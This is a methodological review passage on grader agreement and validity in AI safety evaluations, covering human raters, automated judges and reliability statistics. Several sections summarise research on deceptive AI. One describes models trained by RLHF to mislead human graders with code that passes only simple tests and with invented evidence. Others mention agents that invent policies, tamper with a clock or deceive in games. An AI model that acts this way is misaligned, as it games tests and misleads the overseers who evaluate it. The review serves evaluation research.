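| Hierarchical rater | Several scenarios per agent and overlapping graders | Patz and colleagues' C++ program; a variant by Molenaar and colleagues runs in Mplus and OpenMx | That graders don't share errors about the ideal rating |
| Dawid-Skene | At least three graders, or known answers | *rater* or *poLCA* in R | That graders don't share errors about the true label |
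| Dependent latent class | Four or more graders with a known pattern of sharing, or known answers | *randomLCA* in R, for yes-or-no labels with a random effect | Which graders' errors are related, and how |

With many graders, an analyst can partly test the independence assumptions in the third and fourth rows, because some patterns of agreement would fit those assumptions badly. Three graders may not be enough, as the example of A, B and C shows.

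Computing time can also limit the choice of model. In 2002, Patz and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to fit the hierarchical model to the Florida data on a desktop computer. Molenaar and colleagues designed their variant for tests with more questions, where the original method becomes slow. They demonstrated it on 150 students, ten questions and four raters.

Many safety evaluations have only two graders and one label per transcript, and none of these models can make up for that once the data are collected. If a team can do more grading, having two additional blind graders label a sample of transcripts would let it estimate the original two graders' error rates without an answer key.

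## How well do human graders agree in AI safety evaluations?

Agreement coefficients for human grading in AI safety studies range from below 0.1 to almost 0.9. They come from different tasks, graders and formulas, so it makes little sense to use them to rank the studies or look for a trend. The studies are more useful for their details about how people graded, what the graders could see, and what happened when they disagreed.

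### Psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. They spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings, then independently rated every reply on eight five-point scales. The table shows the three least reliable scales and the most reliable one.

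| Scale | One psychiatrist, ICC(2,1) | Mean of three, ICC(2,k) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

All eight single-rater values are below 0.40, the usual cut-off for poor reliability. The two scales that deal directly with harm are among the least reliable.

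The boundaries scale covers how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and reserved high scores for replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

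Krippendorff's alpha for the boundaries scale was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as some raters scoring low whenever another scored high, but a constant gap in strictness can also produce a negative alpha. If rater A gave every reply a 4 and rater C gave every reply a 2, their scores for the same reply would always differ, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only about half the time. Alpha would be about −1, even though A and C never ranked two replies in opposite orders. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores did rise and fall together a little. If we treat alpha as a one-way ICC, the two coefficients imply that differences in strictness account for roughly 70% of the variance. ICC(3,1), which ignores those differences, would then be about 0.3, still poor.

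In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores. A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed harmless replies even if they offered little help. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. C looked for cultural context and was the strictest overall. The psychiatrists also had to imagine who was receiving each reply, and B pointed out that a colleague might imagine a different person.

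Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because of their clinical philosophies, not measurement error. This is convincing for boundaries, where a standard that C described in the interview explains nearly all of C's scores, but less certain for the other scales. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. The paper also describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm. C's average of 4.73 for severity could therefore mean that C found the replies very dangerous or almost harmless.

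The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the replies with the highest stakes. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement with the mean absolute deviation, which is how far ratings of the same reply spread, in scale points. It was 0.602 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for replies about ADHD, the lowest of any category. The gap between the suicide and ADHD replies was 0.14 points, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26, so it is probably real but small. A wider spread doesn't necessarily mean lower reliability, because the replies about suicide may also have varied more in quality.

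### A coefficient that changed on revision

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. An automated judge scored 8,830 responses. As a check, five people scored 73 of these, though most of the five rated only some of the 73, for 236 ratings in all. Keough chose the 73 to favour responses on which the judge's repeated votes had varied, so they were probably harder than average.

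The first version of the paper reported agreement of 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two graders. Keough later withdrew this number as unreproducible and replaced it with several lower ones.

| Coefficient | Ratings compared | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean kappa between pairs of raters | Yes-or-no verdicts | 0.58 |
| Mean kappa between pairs of raters | Severity from 1 to 5 | 0.21 |
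| Fleiss' kappa | Responses that all five people rated | 0.31 |

The 0.58 is an average of nine of the ten possible pairs, and including the tenth lowers it to 0.52. The figure fell from 0.71 because Keough could no longer find a calculation that supported the original claim, not because the raters came to agree less.

The revised paper still reports a kappa of 0.78 that readers could easily mistake for agreement between people. Its methods section describes the value as "high inter-rater reliability", but it measures agreement between the automated judge and the raters' combined verdict. By that verdict, only 9 of the 73 responses were sycophantic, and the judge missed three of them. The 95% interval for the kappa is 0.42 to 1.00.

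Keough also discloses that he was one of the five raters and that three others were members of his family. The raters didn't know which model had produced each response, but they weren't blind to the study's hypotheses. In describing the panel, Keough doesn't say whether the raters could see one another's scores.

Relatives who have heard the author's ideas about sycophancy may share a notion of what counts as sycophantic, even if each works alone from a clean copy. This dependence is more like that of graders who trained together than that of graders who saw a colleague's notes. Keough recommends repeating the check with an independently recruited panel.

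The ratings contain one possible sign of a shared interpretation. The rubric had separate scales for sycophancy and refusal quality, but the raters treated them as nearly the same thing. After Keough reversed one scale, their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the automated judge on the same responses. The raters may have learned this from Keough, or most people might read the rubric the same way, and only outside raters could settle which explanation is right.

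### One expert or fifteen

Single-score and average-score reliability were especially far apart in a study of simulated counselling. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 complete counselling sessions in Japanese, with one language model playing the counsellor and another the client. The experts worked separately, with no joint calibration, and scored five aspects of counselling quality. This is a safety evaluation only in a loose sense, but it involves the same task of judging a long conversation against a rubric.

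For four of the five scales, the single-expert ICC(2,1) was between 0.20 and 0.26, and the average-score ICC was between 0.79 and 0.84. A reader who saw only the average-score ICC might wrongly conclude that the experts largely agreed.

The second range is probably too high even as a description of the average. It matches what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for 15 ratings per session, which raises 0.20 to 0.79 and 0.26 to 0.84. But each session received only 8 to 10 ratings, and with the median of nine, the formula gives 0.69 and 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues themselves treat the average-score ICCs only as descriptive summaries, not as direct estimates of how reliable their session averages are, because the number and mix of experts varied between sessions.

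The fifth scale measured how well the counsellor softened "sustain talk", which is what clients say in favour of not changing. Its ICC was 0.03 for one expert and 0.30 for the experts' average. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so counsellors had few chances to use the skill. If the sessions barely differed in this respect, the study needed more difficult clients, because training the experts further could not have made their scores reliable.

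The way Kiuchi and colleagues presented the sessions could also have raised agreement. Each expert received sessions in sets of three, labelled Moon, Star and Sun, and each label always stood for the same version of the counsellor. An expert who rated several sets might have noticed that the sessions with one label were usually worse and begun to expect it. Experts who formed the same expectation would agree more, even without seeing one another's scores.

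### Experts who tested the system themselves

In *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated agent skills instead of transcripts. An agent skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with code, that helps an AI agent do a particular job. Hou and colleagues collected 75 skills for medical research tasks, such as designing a study or analysing data. The experts independently gave each skill a quality score from 0 to 100 and one of four release decisions, from "Production Ready" to "Reject".

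The two experts' scores had an ICC(2,1) of 0.30 across the 74 skills they both scored, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.49. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6. They made the same release decision for only 28 of the 75 skills.

Hou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lack of a calibration session before the ratings. Two other features of the design may have contributed. The experts ran each skill on representative tasks and judged the outputs, so they may have seen different outputs from the same skill. Their disagreement would then include variation between runs. "Expert 1" was also two people, one who rated the first 45 skills and another who rated the other 30, but the ICC calculation treats them as a single grader with the same level of strictness throughout.

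The team settled disagreements about release with a fixed rule. If the experts were one level apart, the team chose the level closer to their weighted mean score, and if they were further apart, it chose the more cautious level. The team needed this rule for 48 skills, including all 15 for academic writing but only one of the 15 for designing studies. The rule is quick and preserves both original decisions for later analysis. But it doesn't require anyone to find out why the experts disagreed, so an expert who overlooked a serious fault might never learn of it.

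### Studies with high agreement

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a benchmark called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of them at risk of suicide. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, which gave 450 cases to compare. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. All three chose the same category in 336 cases, and they chose three different categories in only one.

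The clinicians rated independently and didn't know which chatbot they were reading. But they had trained together and received general feedback after every 30 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark. Their agreement may therefore be higher than a new group of clinicians would achieve with the same written rubric.

The pattern of dissent fits this possibility. Each trio included one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists. In the 113 cases where two clinicians outvoted the third, the psychologist was outvoted only 7 times, while an even spread would produce about 38. The psychologists may have made fewer mistakes, or training may have taught the others to score as the psychologists did.

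The clinicians' form probably helped too. It divided the judgement into 30 items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. It also made some agreement automatic. If a clinician decided the user had shown no sign of risk, the other four aspects became "Not Relevant", so one shared decision could count as five agreements. Bentley and colleagues therefore also calculated reliability without those ratings.

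The detailed form is only one possible reason for the contrast with the three psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds and showed them single replies, while the VERA-MH clinicians shared an employer and read whole conversations. Any of these differences could have affected agreement. To isolate the effect of the form, a study would have to randomly assign comparable clinicians to one form or the other and have them rate the same conversations.

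Several teams that study deception also report high agreement. Two specialists in deception by language models independently labelled 600 scenarios for *DECOR* (2026). Annotators for *Lies We Can See* (2026) looked for verbal and non-verbal deception by AI agents in simulated social games. Annotators for *Four Bridges* (2026) classified the behaviour of one agent that has information the other agents in its game lack.

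| Study | People | Material that more than one person labelled | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DECOR* | 2 | 600 scenarios | Kappa of 0.87 for the model's thoughts and 0.84 for its responses |
| *Lies We Can See* | 2 | 20 agents from 10 matches | Kappa of 0.79 |
| *Four Bridges* | 3 | 24 runs | Alpha of 0.71 |

The first row has by far the strongest evidence because of its sample size. Even there, the specialists' kappa for responses in the education scenarios was only 0.55, lower than the overall kappa.

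In *Lies We Can See*, the second annotator labelled only 10 of the 48 matches, but the paper presents its kappa of 0.79 as covering all 48 matches and their 96 deceptive agents. The 10 matches include 20 of those agents, which is too few to distinguish a kappa of 0.79 from a much lower one.

The small sample in *Four Bridges* causes a similar problem when the study compares people with an automated classifier. The three annotators' kappas with the classifier were 0.67, 0.95 and 0.78. The seemingly large gap between the lowest and highest comes from just five runs. Some of the disagreement between people was about the type of deception. When the study grouped the labels into honest, mixed and deceptive, alpha rose to 0.76.

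### Who sees the automated judge's labels

Teams that use human labels to check an automated judge differ in whether the annotators can see the judge's answers.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* describes how the KnownLieBench team kept those answers hidden. Two annotators independently labelled 60 items, seeing only the dialogue and the relevant facts about company policy. The team then resolved their disagreements into consensus labels. The annotators labelled half of the items only after the team had fixed the judge's instructions, so nobody could adjust the instructions to fit those labels. To qualify, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 with the consensus on each half, and no more than 15% of its accusations of lying could contradict the consensus. Only two candidate models passed. One, GPT-5.1, had a kappa of 0.815 over both halves.

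Three annotators for *The Company You Keep* (2026), a study of how models respond to users with traits such as narcissism, also worked without knowing the judge's labels. They coded 55 samples, and the judge's kappa with their majority label was 0.77 on the 52 samples that had one. Excluding the other three can't have changed the figure much, but leaving out undecided cases tends to raise a judge's measured agreement because those cases are often the hardest. *Confidently Deceptive*, which drops the items that people labelled "Unclear", may overstate its monitor's agreement with people for the same reason.

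In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an automated judge scored 32,555 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers against 22 safety criteria. The clinicians who checked a sample saw the judge's answers before recording whether they agreed with them. Alpha among three clinicians was 0.55.

The three clinicians checked the judge's work rather than redoing it, so they could all have accepted the same plausible mistake. The moderate alpha doesn't rule this out, because they might have accepted the judge's mistakes on some conversations and disagreed with one another about others.

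Some papers give too little detail about how their graders worked. For *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of deception in long interactions, three experts marked whether deception occurred in each of 155 rounds from 10 interactions. The study reports a kappa of 0.73 between its automated auditor and the experts. Its description of this check doesn't specify whether the experts saw the auditor's output, whether they worked separately, or how their labels were combined.

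### Judges that agree with people better than people do

An automated judge can agree with human graders more closely than they agree with one another, and researchers sometimes cite this as evidence that the judge is good enough to replace a human grader. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning individual chatbot replies were. The correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply (ICC(2,1) = 0.31) and 0.49 between a clinician's rating and the judge's.

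The judge could get this result without being better than a clinician at recognising harm, because a comparison of two clinicians includes both clinicians' random errors, while a comparison with the judge includes only one clinician's. If the clinicians' errors are independent, a judge that perfectly measured what they have in common would have a correlation of about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with a single clinician. The actual judge's correlation was well below that.

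Hou and colleagues make a less even comparison for agent skills. They report an ICC of 0.45 between their automated audit and the experts' consensus (the average of two experts' scores), compared with 0.30 between the two experts. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the consensus has a reliability of 0.46. If the experts' errors are independent, the audit's ICC with a single expert would be only about 0.36. Even without this adjustment, the 95% intervals for the two published figures overlap (0.25 to 0.61 for the audit and 0.08 to 0.49 for the experts), so the study doesn't establish that the audit agrees with an expert better than a second expert would.

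## Does agreement show that the scores are correct?

Reliability sets only an upper limit on how accurate scores can be, so graders can agree on scores that are wrong. This matters because evaluators care about agreement mostly as a sign that the scores are right.

Suppose a team could check its scores for the refund conversations against a criterion, meaning some independent measure of how deceptive each agent was. If the grading errors are unrelated to the criterion, then:

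correlation of score with criterion = √λ × correlation of true score with criterion

The true score is an average over many gradings, and λ is the blind reliability. The last term can't exceed 1, so the score's correlation with the criterion can't exceed √λ. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, give this as the classical limit on a test's validity. When λ = 0.6, the limit is 0.77.

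Visible notes make the ceiling look higher than it is. In the earlier anchoring example, the two graders' scores correlated at 0.89, and an evaluator who mistook that for reliability would calculate a ceiling of 0.94. The actual ceiling would still be 0.77 for the first grader's scores. It would be 0.87 for the second grader's, because they combine two people's judgements.

This mistake can lead a team to rewrite its rubric when it needs more graders. Suppose the first grader's scores correlate with the criterion at 0.54. Dividing by 0.77 gives 0.70, the correlation the team could expect if it removed all the random grading error. Mistakenly dividing by 0.94 gives only 0.57, which suggests that removing that error would hardly help.

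### Errors that blind graders share

Scores can also be much less accurate than the graders' agreement would allow. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave computer science and electronic engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model was correct. The students' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, so they could have correlated with the right answers at up to 0.79, but the actual correlation was 0.49. Averaging the verdicts of any number of similar students could have raised it to at most about 0.62 (0.49 divided by 0.79).

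The students made the same mistakes partly because they checked programs in the same way. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so they could all approve a program that failed only on hard cases. Wen and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests. The students' approval rate for its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

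In a second task, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. Similar training taught it to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and people accepted 65.1% of them, up from 41.0%. An agent that invents a refund policy could mislead two blind graders in the same way. These experiments used small models and tight time limits, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a current safety evaluation.

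A shared background can produce agreement even without a rubric. Meadows and Billington describe a 1967 experiment in which five examiners graded essays by whatever criteria they liked. Their consistency was 0.95, and nearly all the examiners in the experiment were education students specialising in English. Meadows and Billington also report Charney's argument that essay graders may agree because they respond to obvious but irrelevant features, such as handwriting and length. Transcript graders might similarly respond to an agent's polite tone.

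Rubrics can improve agreement while reducing validity. Meadows and Billington note that a stricter mark scheme may prevent examiners from rewarding good answers that its writers did not foresee. KnownLieBench's strict definition of a lie also makes labels easier to agree on, but graders who follow it will all pass an agent that misleads a customer with true statements. The definition therefore suits a study of lying but not one of deception in general.

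Suppose that 0.4 of the variance in scores comes from real differences in deceptiveness, 0.2 from mistakes shared by all graders with the same training, and 0.4 from each grader's own errors. Two blind graders would have an ICC of 0.6, which suggests that a single grader's scores could correlate with actual deceptiveness at up to √0.6, or 0.77. The true correlation would be √0.4, or 0.63. Blind grading doesn't remove the shared mistakes, because both graders learned them in training.

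### Cox and Pilliner on multiple marking

Examiners argued in the 1960s about whether averaging several people's marks makes them more accurate or only more stable. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) traces the dispute to Wiseman, who in 1949 had teams of four mark essays by eleven-year-olds. He chose markers who were consistent with themselves, but he considered low agreement between experienced teachers desirable because each saw different qualities in an essay. He reported reliability as high as 0.946 for the combined marks.

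Cox objected in 1967 that multiple marking was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner replied in 1969 that the objection holds only when each marker is highly self-consistent but agrees poorly with the others. If the markers agree reasonably well, their combined mark reflects a real consensus, and it becomes more reliable as the team grows.

Suppose four markers marked the same essays twice, and each marker's two sets of marks correlated at 0.9. The table shows the calculated correlation between the team's average and a second average, either from the same four markers or from four new ones.

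| Correlation between different markers | Same four mark again | Four new markers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

In the top row, the average is stable only because the same people repeat their own opinions, as Cox feared. In the bottom row, a new team would give much the same marks. Wood and Quinn, whom Brooks also cites, thought correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 between markers were about right, because they allow for different views but are high enough to address Cox's concern.

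Pilliner's reply shows that a team can have a real consensus, but the consensus may still be wrong, for example if all four markers favour long essays.

Cox's objection applies more clearly to graders who differ on principle. In the mental health study, Psychiatrist A often gave a reply a 4 for boundaries when Psychiatrist C gave it a 2. The average is 3, and it would be 3 again if both kept to their standards, but it would not represent either psychiatrist's view of how clearly an AI should state its limits. Averaging makes more sense when graders notice different things that all matter to the evaluation, such as whether a reply is safe and whether it is kind, though separate scores would still be more informative.

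### The case for a single standard

Exam boards in England take the opposite approach. According to Brooks, they consider a mark "truer" when a more senior examiner gives it, and assistant examiners have to apply the senior examiner's standard. Meadows and Billington accept that differences between markers can have some value, but argue that public examinations should not allow them because grades matter too much to candidates.

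Safety evaluations have similar reasons to use a fixed rubric and a single standard. A developer comparing two versions of a model needs the same behaviour to count as a failure both times. A company disputing a failure needs a written rule to argue about, and averaging four graders' private standards doesn't provide one.

Extra markers may also help only modestly. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), from England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes a study by Black of more than 500,000 marks from live exams, in which double marking improved reliability only slightly. Ofqual concluded that better questions and mark schemes would help more.

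When graders all use a single standard, high agreement mainly shows that they have learned to apply it. It doesn't show that the standard is right, and even senior examiners can disagree, as two did in Fearnley's exam study. A fixed standard is still the better choice for a pass-or-fail decision, as long as people outside the team have tested it.

### Comparing separate pools of graders

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose one such test. Two separate pools of people label the same items, and the analyst measures how well individuals in one pool agree with individuals in the other:

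cross-kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The analyst finds the observed disagreement by pairing every label from one pool with every label from the other pool for the same item. The expected disagreement also includes pairs from different items. In an example from Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, two pools of two people label four items. The labels disagree in 25% of the 16 same-item pairs and 43.75% of all 64 pairs, so cross-kappa is 1 − 0.25/0.4375 = 0.43.

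A low cross-kappa can mean that the pools have different standards or that people within each pool are inconsistent. To separate these causes, Wong and colleagues divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two pools' internal reliabilities. The normalised value is close to 1 when inconsistency within the pools is the only cause. Wong and colleagues applied both measures to labels that people in three cities gave to facial expressions in videos.

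| Emotion | Pools | Agreement within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, both pools had fair internal agreement but did not agree with each other at all. A study run only in Kuala Lumpur would have found agreement of 0.64 and no sign of the problem. A safety team could look for similar differences by giving its rubric and a sample of transcripts to graders at another organisation.

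Comparing kappa within and between pools can also help detect copying. Suppose two pools have the same standards, and kappa is 0.60 both within and between them under blind grading. If the second grader in one pool then copies a random half of the first grader's labels, kappa within that pool rises to 0.80 but cross-kappa stays at 0.60. The normalised value falls from 1 to 0.87, which makes the pools' standards look more different than they are. Wong and colleagues advise comparing a pool's internal agreement with that of trusted annotators. If the pool's agreement is much higher, they list collusion and overly simple guidelines among the possible reasons.

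Two pools of graders may agree well and both be wrong, because the same rubric or persuasive answer can mislead them both. Comparing their scores with known answers can reveal this kind of error, for example in a case where METR knew that an agent had tampered with the clock.

When a team has no such cases, it can plant some, but graders must not be able to recognise them. Brooks describes an experiment by Braun in which examiners marked photocopied scripts alongside their normal work. Some admitted treating the photocopies differently, despite instructions to mark them as usual.

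Known answers work best for questions of fact, such as whether an agent changed a clock. A question of judgement, such as whether a reply was too cold, may not have a correct answer. Unofficial Google Data Science notes that the best available reference answers often come from experts, who also disagree and make mistakes. For questions of judgement, the best check may be a comparison with a separate pool of experts.

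### What this means for automated judges

Teams often validate an automated judge by comparing judge-human agreement with agreement between humans. Shared records can distort either measurement. Suppose two blind graders have a kappa of 0.60 with each other, and the judge has a kappa of 0.55 with each of them. The table shows what happens if graders copy a random half of the labels they can see, assuming that the judge and both graders give yes labels equally often.

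| What the graders see | Kappa between graders | Kappa between judge and grader | Judge as a share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transcript | 0.60 | 0.55 | 92% |
| The second grader also sees the first grader's labels | 0.80 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Both graders also see the judge's labels | 0.68 | 0.78 | 115% |

The judge's labels are identical in all three rows. When the second grader can see the first one's labels, the judge seems much worse than a person because the human benchmark has risen. When both graders can see the judge's labels, the judge seems better than a person. The second error is probably more dangerous, since it could lead a team to stop using human graders. Schroeder and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with real annotators.

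*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) uses a human benchmark in this way. Its judge had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority vote of the human annotators, who averaged 0.724 with one another, so the paper reports that the judge reached 67% of human agreement. If shared notes had raised the human figure from 0.60 to 0.724, the judge would really have reached 80%. Comparing the judge with a majority vote also favours it, as comparing with a consensus did in the study of agent skills. A fairer comparison would test each annotator against the majority of the others.

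*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a more even comparison. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the test to an LLM judge, using three graduate students and 120 questions. The judge had a winning rate of 0.67, meaning it did at least as well as two of the three students, after a small allowance in its favour. Copying would distort this test too, because the judge would have been more likely to fail if the students had seen one another's labels and more likely to pass if they had seen the judge's.

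A judge can match the human benchmark and still make different mistakes from people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, the second annotator saw neither the first annotator's labels nor the judge's. Kappa for whether the model kept its original claim, a question with four possible labels, was 0.54 between the people and 0.52 between the judge and a person. Because these values are close, the study suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in the fine distinctions between labels. But where both people chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Those should have been the easier cases, so some of the difficulty seems specific to the judge. Its agreement rose to 85.2% when the study reduced the labels to "keep" and "drop".

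The result can also depend on which person the judge is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the verdicts of the judge, GPT-5.2, matched one annotator's on 82.4% of claims and another's on 94.1%. Using only one annotator would have hidden this uncertainty. The annotators labelled different claims, so the gap may reflect differences between the samples as well as between the annotators.

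Several other teams, like KnownLieBench's, hide the judge's output from annotators. For *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a person who could not see the judge's results checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 93. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) hid both the judge's scores and the models' names, and kept 108 examples out of the set it used to tune the judge. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used four people and two AI models as raters and reported the judge's agreement with each group separately, which is useful because AI raters may share the judge's errors.

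Even careful blind validation measures only how closely a judge's verdicts match people's. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, 0.59 with a check that ran just the two simplest tests, and 0.49 with the right answers. A team that chose its judge by agreement with the students would therefore have preferred the two-test check to a judge that was always right.
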